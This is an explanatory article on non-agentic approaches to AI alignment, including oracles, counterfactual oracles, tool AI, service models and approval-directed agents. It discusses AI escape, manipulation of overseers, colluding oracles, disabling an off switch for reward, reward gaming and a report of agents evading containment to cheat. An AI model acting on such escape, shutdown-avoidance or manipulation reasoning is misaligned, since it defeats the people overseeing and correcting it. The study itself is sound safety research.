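# The rise and decline of non-agentic approaches to AI alignment

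## What it means to prevent an AI from becoming a goal-seeker

Non-agentic approaches to AI alignment are proposals for building capable AI that has no goals of its own. AI alignment is the research field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. One of its main concerns is that an AI pursuing a goal in the world could come into conflict with people. From about 2012, several researchers hoped to avoid this problem by never building goal-seeking systems. Their designs included systems that answer questions, systems that imitate people, and systems trained to look only one step ahead. Interest in most of these designs declined as AI companies turned to autonomous agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Since 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has led an attempt to revive the approach under the name Scientist AI.

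### Agents and predictors

An agent, or goal-seeker, is a system that chooses its outputs for the effects they will have on the world. A non-agentic system may contain just as much knowledge, and its outputs may have large effects, but no part of it chooses outputs for those effects.

Publishing an election forecast can shift votes. A forecaster who reports 60 percent because the evidence supports it is predicting, but one who reports the same number to keep one party's supporters at home is acting as an agent. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish honestly predicting what agents will do from making predictions in order to steer events. An honest predictor still needs a good model of how other agents plan and deceive, so detailed knowledge of goals doesn't prove that it has any of its own.

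Agency comes in degrees. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) places a thermostat near the bottom, a chess engine that plans many moves ahead above it, and a human who revises goals over decades higher still. He also shows that the thermostat pursues its target only in a shallow way. If it is connected to a cooler instead of a heater, it will freeze the room, because it responds to each fall in temperature by running the cooler more. To keep succeeding after such a change, a system would need a model of how its actions work.

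In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) break agency into goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to the system. In their example, someone with locked-in syndrome can be very intelligent but have no affordances. A developer could in principle reduce any of the three. Isolating a system from the outside world reduces its affordances, and narrowing its knowledge reduces its intelligence. The non-agentic proposals tried to reduce goal-directedness while keeping the intelligence.

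In the September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio calls words like "seek" and "pursue" shorthand for a mechanism, as when people speak of a plant seeking sunlight. They mean that the system behaves as if it had a goal, and imply nothing about consciousness.

### How training can produce goals

Developers build today's language models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network processes a huge amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The penalty at each position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The text is fixed, so the model's outputs cannot change what comes next in it. Researchers call the result a base model. Bengio points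 out that pretraining is not entirely free of goals, because people pursuing goals wrote the text and its patterns reflect those goals.

The second stage is reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and error. The system acts, a person or a program returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The rule that takes the system from what it has observed to what it does next is its policy. An episode is one run of a task from start to finish, and the horizon is how far ahead rewards count. The standard objective is to find the policy π that makes the expected discounted sum of rewards as large as possible:

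$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step of the episode, and γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. E is the average over everything left to chance.

Suppose an episode has two steps. The system can answer at once, which earns 1 now and nothing later, or spend the first step preparing, which earns 0 now and 3 at the second step if it is still running. Its operators switch it off between the steps one time in five. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, answering at once is worth 1 and preparing is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 3 = 2.16, so training favours preparing. If the system can also disable the off switch while preparing, that option is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Staying switched on earns no reward in itself, so the extra 0.54 comes entirely from the reward available after the possible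 shutdown. With γ = 0, disabling the switch has no advantage, because both kinds of preparation are worth nothing.

According to Bengio, RL trains language models to reason towards answers that a program can check, to act through software tools, and to behave in ways that human raters approve of. The last use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second network usually learns to predict the raters' scores and supplies the reward.

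A reward does not determine the goal a system ends up with. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rewarded a game-playing system only for collecting a coin, which always lay at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the system ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Its earlier behaviour had been compatible with both collecting the coin and reaching the end, and it had learned the wrong goal. Developers therefore cannot infer a system's goal from its reward function, and this was part of the appeal of a system with no goal.

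### Why many goals lead to the same means

An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps with something else. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that advanced systems would tend to acquire the same few instrumental goals, whatever their designers wanted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave this idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that an agent with a goal that reaches into the future can usually do something to further that goal if it still exists then. The agent therefore has a reason to preserve itself, even if it places no value on survival for its own sake. It also has a reason to resist changes to its goal, because if its aims change, it will do less to achieve its present ones.

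*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this mathematically. It models the world as a set of states with possible moves between them, and defines a state's power roughly as the reward an agent could secure from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a dead end, such as being shut down, collects that one state's reward forever, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two places to stay gets the better of two random draws, which averages 2/3. The paper proves that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where shutdown is possible, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The theorem concerns perfectly optimal policies, and the paper leaves trained, imperfect systems to later work.

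Several philosophers doubt that agents will pursue something just because it would be useful for a goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds this gap in Bostrom's own wording. It argues that even if power would help to realise a goal, agents may not seek it, because they have many goals and will not sacrifice all of them to one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same objection about self-preservation, arguing that its usefulness supports the prediction that agents will seek it only with extra assumptions about what else an agent values and how strongly. J. Dmitri Gallow takes a middle position in *Instrumental Divergence*. Using decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires, he finds that they are biased towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom supposed, and towards choices that leave less to chance.

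The two-step example shows that the objection is partly right, because a second goal with enough weight removes the incentive to disable the off switch. If the system loses 1 point for touching the switch, disabling it is worth 1.7, less than the 2.16 for leaving it alone. But someone has to think of the off switch and every other means to the same end, and set each penalty high enough. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody knows how to write such a list in full. The critics have shown that catastrophe does not follow from goal-seeking alone, which weakens the case for giving up agents regardless of what is lost. They have not shown how to choose the weights, which a system without goals would not need.

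### Proxies, and two ways to fool them

A reward is a measurable proxy for what the developer wants, and proxies have a known weakness. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. The popular version of this, Goodhart's law, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Bengio and colleagues retell a story, which they call apocryphal, about a nail factory that met a quota for the number of nails by making masses of tiny useless ones. When the quota changed to weight, the factory made a few enormous ones.

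Some failures of this kind can happen without any cunning on the AI's part. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, start with a score that equals true quality plus random noise. Picking the highest scores therefore also favours answers with high noise. If quality and noise vary equally and follow bell curves, an answer that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points above average in true quality. This problem affects every inexact measure, and the harm depends on the size of the rare, extreme errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They prove that long tails in the error favour the strong form.

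Informative answers tend to be longer, so a network that learns to predict raters' scores for a language model's answers may learn to reward length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses this example to illustrate how training the language model on the predicted scores can then produce longer answers that are no better. This can happen even if the language model has no concept of a rater. Flattery can arise in the same way, since raters often prefer agreeable text to true text.

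A system can exploit a measure on purpose only if it understands the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call this type of exploitation adversarial. They mention the bounty that British authorities in India supposedly paid for dead cobras, which led people who knew what was being counted to breed them. Bengio and colleagues compare an AI to a bear cub whose trainer rewards tricks with fish, and which can take the fish once it is grown. An AI that understands how its reward reaches it could likewise seize the mechanism, and would then have reason to hide its plan until nobody could stop it. The 2022 scaling study set adversarial exploitation aside because its models were too weak for it, but warned that later ones might not be. By September 2026 Bengio was writing about agents that had broken out of containment to cheat on their tasks while trying to avoid detection.

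Accidental errors and deliberate exploitation call for different remedies. If an AI's answers have grown long-winded, its overseer, meaning the person, group or model whose judgement scores the AI, can notice and correct for length. The flaw then shrinks, because nothing is working to preserve it. A system that models its overseer will look for any remaining gap in the scoring, and a more capable system will be better at finding one. Prevention strategies aim to ensure that no part of the AI exploits the scoring on purpose. They leave accidental errors in place, betting that people can find and fix errors that the AI isn't trying to hide.

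The other response is to accept that the AI will be a goal-seeker and make the measure harder to fool. Developers can give raters more information or more time, add independent checks, or have another AI inspect proposed actions, but the checks must improve as fast as the AI does. Developers who try to prevent goal-seeking must instead show that the goals are really absent and will stay absent.

### Principled and competitive reasons

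Developers may drop an idea for principled or competitive reasons. A principled reason, such as the idea not working, would hold even if the developer had no rivals and cost did not matter. A competitive reason is that the idea makes systems weaker, slower or less profitable than rival ones. Asking whether a developer with no rivals would have kept the idea usually separates the two.

If critics show that a supposedly goal-free system acquires goals once it becomes capable enough, even a developer with no competitors would abandon it, so the reason for abandoning it is principled. If the system stays safe but takes ten times as long to answer, that developer could wait, so the reason is competitive. Some cases are harder to classify. A design too weak to do the job that justified it, such as checking the work of a stronger AI, would fail even without competitors.

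Competitive pressure is strong. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion US dollars, and argue that rivalry between companies and between states favors more autonomous systems. If so, developers could abandon a sound idea without anyone refuting it. But these researchers are promoting an alternative, and their argument is about the whole field, so it doesn't show whether any particular idea was sound. An idea may well have been both uncompetitive and mistaken.

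A third possibility is that developers absorb a design into ordinary practice in changed form. They may keep one part, such as a human judge who scores outputs, and discard the part that was supposed to keep the system from having goals. The safety argument may then no longer hold, even though the name and the technique remain in use.

### Timeline, 2012 to 2026

- **2012:** Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analyse oracle AI. Holden Karnofsky, a charity evaluator, argues for tool AI.
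- **2014:** Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposes approval-directed agents.
- **2015 onwards:** Christiano and others debate AIs that imitate people.
- **2017:** Christiano and colleagues train deep RL systems on human preferences, the basis of RLHF.
- **2019 onwards:** Alignment researchers take up myopia as a safety property.
- **2020:** OpenAI presents GPT-3, a large language model trained to predict text.
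- **2022:** The simulator view of language models appears. OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **2024:** OpenAI releases o1, a reasoning model.
- **2025:** Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI.
- **2026:** Bengio and colleagues publish a formal safety argument for its central component, the Predictor.

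## Oracles and tool AI

One way to keep a powerful AI from doing harm is to let it do nothing except answer questions. AI safety researchers call such a system an oracle. The name comes from Bostrom, according to the *Oracle AI* entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this debate. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, all then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examines how people might control an oracle.

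The three authors argued that machine intelligence need not stop at the human level, and that a superintelligent system, meaning one that far outperforms people, could direct the future according to flawed goals. Giving it the right goals had turned out to be much harder than researchers expected, and restricting its actions looked more manageable. An oracle could still explain how a disease spreads, and people would decide what to do about it. The authors considered physical barriers around the machine (known as boxing), ways to measure its accuracy, which questions were safe to ask, and the risk that the oracle would persuade its keepers to let it out. They thought restricting the system might reduce the danger but would not remove it.

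The oracle in these discussions is still a goal-seeker, so safety depends on whether answers by themselves can do harm.

### How an answer can act on the world

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assumed that the box was perfect, so that the AI could affect the world only through what it wrote. They also assumed that the oracle was arbitrarily intelligent and earned its highest possible reward by escaping, because a design that is safe under those conditions should also be safe for weaker systems. In their model, at least one of the oracle's possible outputs would eventually lead to its release, and an oracle that maximises reward chooses such an output. It might contain a bribe, a threat or a show of goodwill, or look like an ordinary answer whose consequences no reader foresees. They mention informal role-playing games in which one person played the oracle, another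 played the supervisor, and the oracle player escaped surprisingly often.

An oracle rewarded for correct answers could gain from escaping, because it could then earn more reward by taking over extra computers or by making people ask it easy questions.

An oracle can also steer events without escaping or saying anything false. Suppose a bank has a 5 percent chance of a run this month if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing a forecast of 5 percent leaves that chance unchanged. Publishing a forecast of 90 percent leads depositors to withdraw their money, which raises the chance to 90 percent. Both forecasts are accurate, so an auditor who checked hundreds of the 90 percent forecasts would find that about nine in ten came true and would see no error.

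Accuracy therefore doesn't settle which forecast the oracle gives. If it chooses its forecast for the score, the choice can turn on a detail of the scoring that nobody thought about. Let F be the outcome, 1 for a run and 0 for no run, and let o be the forecast. A common penalty is the squared error, (F − o)². An accurate forecast of o has an average penalty of o(1 − o), which is 0.0475 at 5 percent and 0.09 at 90 percent, so the oracle would publish the calm forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a closely related score:

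$$S(F, o) = 2Fo - o^2$$

This equals minus the squared error plus F². When the oracle cannot influence F, the extra term does not change the best forecast. When it can, the extra term rewards bank runs. An accurate forecast earns o² on average, which is 0.0025 for the calm forecast and 0.81 for the alarming one, so the oracle scores higher by causing the run.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

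Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle removes readers from the calculation. One episode goes like this:

1. People ask a question whose answer a machine can check later, such as whether the bank will suffer a run this month. The oracle writes down its forecast.
2. A random process decides whether to hide the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the hiding an erasure, and it happens rarely, say one time in a hundred.
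3. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the forecast.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the forecast. An automatic system waits until the month is over, compares the forecast with what happened, and gives the oracle its score.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S must be a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true expectation. The score above qualifies because, if p is the chance of a run, the average score is 2op − o², which is highest at o = p. Since the oracle earns a score only after an erasure, the relevant p is the chance of a run when nobody has read the forecast, and no forecast can change that chance.

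In the bank example, that chance is 5 percent whatever the oracle writes:

| Forecast | Average score if people read it | Average score if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 90 percent | 0.81 | −0.72 |

The alarming forecast loses its advantage because no depositor reads it and makes it come true. If one answer in a hundred is erased, both numbers in the last column shrink a hundredfold but keep their order, so the counterfactual oracle answers 5 percent. It also gains nothing from a message that persuades someone to open the box, because it is rewarded only in episodes where nobody reads its output. The oracle must not be able to tell in advance which episodes those are, or it would have no reason to answer well in the others.

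In this example, the 5 percent forecast is also right when people read it, but that need not happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When the forecast was erased before anyone saw it, each company made a fixed profit between 0 and 25. When the forecast was public, the company made 70 percent of that profit plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on public ones. For a company that would earn 6 without a public forecast, the network learns to forecast 6. If that forecast is made public, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A public forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

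This loss of accuracy is often harmless, and sometimes it is what people want. A health ministry that asks how many people will fall ill usually needs the figure for a world that hasn't reacted to the warning. Other limits are more serious. An automatic system must be able to grade the answer after an erasure, using sources that the oracle cannot tamper with. The oracle can usefully answer "Will this treatment work?" only if somebody tests the treatment in the episodes where the answer stays hidden. A request for a new treatment, or for an explanation of how one works, doesn't fit the format unless someone can turn it into a forecast of something measurable.

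The operators also must not seek an answer to an erased question elsewhere. If they put it to a second oracle and read that answer, the first oracle's best forecast describes a world in which people have read a forecast. If the first oracle expects the second to publish a 90 percent chance of a bank run, its own best forecast is 90 percent as well, and erasure no longer protects against self-fulfilling forecasts. The operators must therefore do without an answer in every episode that teaches the oracle anything, and if one answer in a hundred is erased, it learns from only one question in a hundred. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow many questions to share one erasure, which reduces this drawback.

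A larger problem is that their model assumes the oracle maximises the reward its designers wrote down. If it learned some other goal, as the game-playing system that ran past the coin did, giving it no reward for published answers would not make those answers safe.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rorke's low-bandwidth oracle lets people read every answer but restricts what the answers can be. The operators list outputs they are confident are harmless, in the extreme case only "yes" and "no", and the oracle picks one, so it can't write a message that persuades someone to release it. Operators who want freer answers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. The reward for each answer must depend on that answer alone, because otherwise the oracle could spread a dangerous message over a series of harmless answers.

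People read this oracle's answers and act on them, so it can take questions that no automatic system could grade. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the oracle picks the most promising research project from a list. The sponsors fund that project and another drawn at random, and the oracle's reward is how much better its choice does, which the sponsors can judge by their own opinion. For a question such as which company's shares will do best next week, the reward can depend on rank. With eleven companies on the list, naming the best earns 1, the third best 0.8 and the worst 0.

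Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers doesn't prevent self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose a bank's regulator allows only the answers "run" and "no run", and publishing "run" would start a panic. If "no run" would be right 95 percent of the time and "run" 90 percent, an oracle rewarded for being right says "no run". If the panic were a little worse and made a run 99 percent certain, the oracle would say "run". Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking only questions for which publishing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. Operators must therefore know a good deal about the answer's effects before they ask.

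Combining short answers brings back the danger that operators avoid by limiting an oracle to a short list. Suppose they trust any 5-bit message, of which there are 32, and have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the remaining 5. Even if each of the 32 messages is safe alone, some of the 1,024 pairs may not be, and two oracles that would both gain from escaping could each supply half of a dangerous message. The method works only if the operators can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second, and many valuable questions can't be split this way.

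### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Both of these designs accept that the system inside the box has goals. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned that premise. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) explained why he would not recommend the institute, which studied how to give a future superintelligence goals in harmony with human ones. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 percent even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that the goals were safe, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

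Karnofsky's alternative was an AI that works like Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look again. Karnofsky described an agent as a program with two instructions: calculate which action would maximise some quantity, then carry it out. A tool makes the same calculation, but shows it to the user instead of acting on it, along with the action's likely effects and the alternatives that also scored well. He argued that in most software, programmers can separate calculating from executing, so they can always choose to display the result. He considered a tool quite unlike an oracle in a box because a tool has no motive to hold in check, and he saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone.

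Karnofsky also answered three objections he had heard in conversation. The first was that a self-improving AI must become an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and become a better tool. The second was that a tool would have to act to gather data. He replied that it could treat its data as given and print suggestions for collecting more. The third was that people would build agents anyway in a race for power. He granted that they might, but thought that programmers reckless enough to do so would also ignore any theory of safe goals, and that the remedy was therefore security against such people.

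Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied the same year. He focused on the instruction to show the user the calculation, which sounds trivial for a road map but is difficult for a hard problem. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure a cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein folds as predicted. The tool has to choose a few things to tell the user from a vast number of possibilities, and something has to guide that choice.

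If a program chooses its answers by how closely the user's beliefs end up matching the truth, it models the user and picks words for their effect on the user's mind. This makes it an agent whose actions are explanations. In one commenter's example, which Yudkowsky took up, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program answers that death is near and unavoidable. The patient despairs and takes his own life, so the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost. If the program instead chooses its answers by how well things turn out for the user, it may tell useful falsehoods. Yudkowsky's general complaint was that the danger reappears when someone tries to write the English phrase "just make suggestions" as mathematics.

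He was right that the display needs its own design, but his argument doesn't show that every such design is an agent. Google Maps draws its routes by fixed rules and isn't rewarded for what drivers do next. A tool's programmers could have one part score the plans and another describe them by rules that ignore the user's reaction. But fixed rules explain hard problems badly, so users would have to take more on trust. Accurate scoring also wouldn't prevent the top-ranked plan from being one that frees the AI, an objection critics have raised to planning tools in general.

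### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report by Eric Drexler of the Future of Humanity Institute, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any intellectual task, as an open-ended collection of services such as translating, designing, testing and planning. Researchers had long pictured AGI as one mind with one set of goals. Drexler's collection is general because it includes the service of building new services. AI research is itself a set of tasks, so developers can automate it piece by piece without a program that rewrites itself. The model includes agents, but only as products with limited jobs. In a January 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler called the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive".

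Medical research is one of Drexler's examples. A single powerful agent ordered to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler pointed out that nobody organises research as a single task. Some systems would model cells and others would run experiments or compare grant proposals, while regulators, physicians and patients would keep the roles that law and custom already give them. Human oversight adds little burden here because it is already part of the work.

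Drexler also addressed the manipulative adviser. Suppose an adviser can recommend a plan worth 10 to the client, which the client would accept 30 percent of the time, or a plan worth 6, which the client would accept 90 percent of the time. If training scores advice by its actual results, the first plan averages 3 and the second 5.4, so training favours the worse plan, along with any wording that pushes clients to accept. If training instead scores advice by what would happen if the client accepted, the better plan scores 10 against 6, and pushy wording adds nothing. Like the erasures, this rule removes the reader's reaction from the reward. Drexler warned that competition might still favour systems whose messages appeal to clients for the wrong reasons.

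Drexler was also less worried about collusion than Armstrong and O'Rourke. Bostrom had suggested putting a question to several slightly different oracles and comparing their answers. Drexler argued that collusion among such systems is fragile and that developers can easily disrupt it. They can give the systems different knowledge and roles, have some compete to propose solutions and others to find flaws, and give the critics no memory of earlier rounds. Armstrong and O'Rourke's two oracles collude because both gain from escape and neither gains by exposing the other, so a reward for exposure would change their incentives. Neither side tested its view on systems that could collude.

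Drexler warned that the services could help people build dangerous agents, strengthen criminals, or supply harmful products that users find hard to resist. Linked services might also begin to behave like an agent without anyone designing them to, and he saw no sharp line between safe and unsafe arrangements. But he argued that if services can do everything a unified agent can, there is little reason to run the agent's extra risk.

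### When people want more than answers

That comparison fails if people want something from an agent that services and answers cannot give them. Yudkowsky had already noted that much software acts without consulting anyone. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. He explained that human advice is usually too expensive or adds too little. The essayist Gwern Branwen later built a full economic case against tool AI. These arguments explain why people might prefer agents, but they don't show that tools are flawed or deceptive.

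Drexler expected competition to give AI systems control of fast tactical decisions but not strategic ones. In missile defence or high-frequency trading, a side that waits for human decisions loses. Strategic decisions are slower and have higher stakes. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a person can choose among them quickly if necessary. Drexler concluded that senior decision makers would keep their authority without falling behind their rivals. The argument is sound for a general or a chief executive with a few large choices to make, but much weaker for an office worker with two hundred small tasks, who would take about as long to review the options as to do the work.

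The oracle's faults are of a different kind, because even a developer with no rivals would face them. An oracle that chooses answers for their effects has a reason to manipulate its readers, and the repairs work only for certain questions. Armstrong kept looking for repairs but had little confidence in the unmodified design. In 2017 he and O'Rourke wrote that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users. Armstrong's undated slides, *AI safety*, list boxed oracles, goalless oracles and tool AI under the heading "solutions", in quotation marks, and note flaws that include lying and tools turning into maximisers. Bengio and colleagues regard the 2012 analysis and its successors as attempts to contain a superintelligence that has already been built, so they propose training a predictor that never acquires a stake in its answers.

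Drexler looked back at his report in 2023, after OpenAI released its large language model GPT-4. He thought his general picture of AI development had held up well, but he had expected many specialised systems, and a single language model could now translate, summarise and write code. This weakened his argument that packing every ability into one system would add needless complexity. He still knew of no persuasive case that a single powerful agent would be safer or more valuable than an equally capable team of systems with limited tasks. But language models had made general agents easier to build than he had expected, and he now thought people would probably build them.

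## Approval-directed agents

Oracles and tools leave the acting to people, which becomes a burden when there are thousands of small decisions. In his 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an AI that acts by itself without pursuing a goal. The agent estimates how its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

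### Rating actions instead of outcomes

A goal-directed agent compares outcomes. It has a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and it picks the action with the best expected outcome. An approval-directed agent compares the actions themselves:

$$a_{\text{goal}} = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[U(\text{outcome}) \mid a\right]$$

$$a_{\text{approval}} = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[V(a)\right]$$

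Here a is an action, "arg max" picks the action that makes the quantity after it largest, and E is an average, as before. V(a) is how good the overseer would, on reflection, consider the action. The notation V comes from *Abstract approval-direction*, which Christiano wrote about a year later.

An overseer may rate an action highly because of the good it will do, but a consequence that only the agent can foresee adds nothing to the rating. A goal-directed chess program plays the moves that win, while an approval-directed one plays the moves its overseer believes are good.

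In the earlier two-step example, an RL system gained 0.54 by disabling its off switch, because it could then collect a later reward. An approval-directed agent chooses actions by how its overseer would rate them, not by adding up later rewards, and an overseer who wants a working switch would rate disabling it badly. Christiano considered an agent that has firm instructions to turn off but believes it could serve its users better by staying on. If the overseer would rate shutting down highly, the agent shuts down. The overseer can make exceptions for emergencies, but would base them on what the agent actually knows.

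### As good as the weaker of the two

The main limit, which Christiano acknowledged, is that the agent acts only on decisions that look good both to it and to its overseer, so its decisions are only as good as the weaker of the two could make. If the agent could predict the overseer perfectly, it would do whatever the overseer would have told it to do.

He gave several reasons why this could still be useful. The agent predicts the overseer's ratings, so the overseer doesn't have to rate most actions and one person can oversee many agents. The imagined overseer can also take far longer over a decision than a real one could, with help from computers, assistants and hindsight. And the overseer can judge small steps, such as each of a chess program's choices about which line of play to examine next, rather than its final move. A program that makes billions of such choices, each guided by a prediction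 of the overseer's careful judgment, could play much better than the overseer.

Judging an action also takes less wisdom than judging a whole future. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond and an agent has to pick one. The overseer can rate its choice fairly with only the agent's evidence and at least as much time to think as the agent had. But the overseer might have to settle what a good society is before judging which of two futures, each billions of years long, is better.

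In a later essay on Arbital, however, Christiano wrote that approval-directed agents have only as much foresight as their users, who must be roughly their intellectual peers. He thought it would be enough if a person could evaluate in a few days a decision that the AI makes in seconds. He expected people to use AI assistants to meet this standard, an idea he developed under the name amplification.

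### What happens when something goes wrong

Developers of a goal-directed agent must settle many questions in advance, including what it values, what it believes at the start and how it treats tiny chances of enormous payoffs. If they choose badly, the agent may have reason to preserve the mistake. Christiano called this lock-in. An approval-directed agent leaves these questions open until they arise, and then does what the overseer would approve of. It can repair its own design if the overseer would want that.

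Christiano also argued that the design would fail gracefully. If the overseer were apathetic and looked at each proposal only superficially, the agent would do careless work. People would notice and correct the problem, unless the overseer approved of actions that hid it. By contrast, an agent with slightly wrong goals would have a motive to hide its mistakes.

In the comments on the later essay, Christiano reported an objection from Yudkowsky. A system that learns to predict people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises some quantity, get the quantity slightly wrong, and kill its users because that scores highest. Christiano replied that this would be an absurdly bad prediction of what people approve of, since a system needs only a vague understanding of people to know that they don't approve of being killed.

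Another commenter, Ryan Carey, thought the answer depended on how the agent picks its actions. If it draws them from the range of things people ordinarily do, a small error in its model of people probably does little harm. If it searches all possible actions for the one with the highest predicted rating, it may find one far outside that range, where the model is wrong.

### The bridge

The agent's behavior also depends on how the overseer assigns ratings. In Christiano's example, an agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and that the overseer knows whether it will hold. Suppose the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. The best action is to cross if the bridge is sound and to take a detour if it isn't. The agent expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for the detour, so it crosses.

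The trouble is that this scale gives a fatal crash and a wasted half-hour the same rating of 0. An overseer can fix it by giving a very bad rating to a crash and taking off only a little for excessive caution. Suppose the detour earns 0.995 whether or not the bridge is sound:

| Rating scale | Action | Bridge holds (99 percent) | Bridge collapses (1 percent) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
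| All or nothing | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| All or nothing | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Scaled | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Scaled | Detour | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

The agent now takes the detour. On this scale a crash is 200 times as bad as a detour, so the agent avoids the bridge whenever it estimates the chance of collapse at more than 0.5 percent.

Christiano's other remedy is to judge the action by what the agent knew. Crossing then gets a low rating if the agent didn't know that the bridge was safe, even if the bridge holds. He recommended using both remedies, though rating such a crossing correctly requires the overseer to understand what the agent believed. He also suggested that in high-stakes cases the overseer should sometimes make the agent ask for instructions even when it already knows the answer, so that it will also ask when it only thinks it knows.

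### Goals inside the agent

Christiano had three main concerns about his proposal. He wondered whether an approval-directed agent could be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely capable overseer, and whether developers could define approval through examples alone. He was cautiously optimistic about both. He thought the most important question was whether anyone could build an intelligent agent of this kind without introducing internal goal-seeking, and he guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

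The rule specifies which action the agent should take, but not how to predict a rating. Predicting what someone would think after hours of reflection is difficult, and part of the agent might pursue accurate prediction as a goal, running whichever calculations help. More computing power would also help, so this part could have the usual instrumental reason to acquire it.

Christiano's answer was to apply the rule inside the agent too. The agent would run a calculation because the overseer would approve of running it, not because the result would improve its prediction. The rule can't cover every calculation, because predicting the overseer's approval also takes calculation. At some point the program just follows its instructions or a simple learned habit. Christiano pointed out that the same is true of goal-directed programs, which don't check every movement of a number in memory against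 their goal.

He doubted that every way of building AI would allow this. Developers might search through a huge number of programs, treating each as a black box and keeping those that behave intelligently. Selecting for approval in this way would be difficult, he wrote, because there is little data on what people approve of and the developers would have no control over how the winning program works inside. The program might also earn approval in every test and do something else afterwards, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction but didn't make them reliably maximise it. He found such a search worrying for any approach to safety, but in 2014 he thought it unlikely.

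Deep learning has turned out to resemble that search in the respects that worried him. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, works out how a small change to each of the network's internal numbers would affect its score, and adjusts them all to improve it. This is more informed than testing whole programs, because it uses the details of the network's calculations. But it shapes those calculations only to improve the final score, and nobody chooses what they are. Pretraining has eased the shortage of data, since a network trained on a great deal of human writing needs fewer ratings to learn what people like. But developers still don't control the internal steps, and good results in tests still don't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, as the game-playing system that ran past the coin showed.

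Christiano soon changed his mind about this part of the essay. In a later note, he wrote that developers could probably build approval-directed agents through powerful black-box search or gradient descent after all, and that his main priority was to make this work or find out exactly what prevented it.

### Finding the overseer's mistakes

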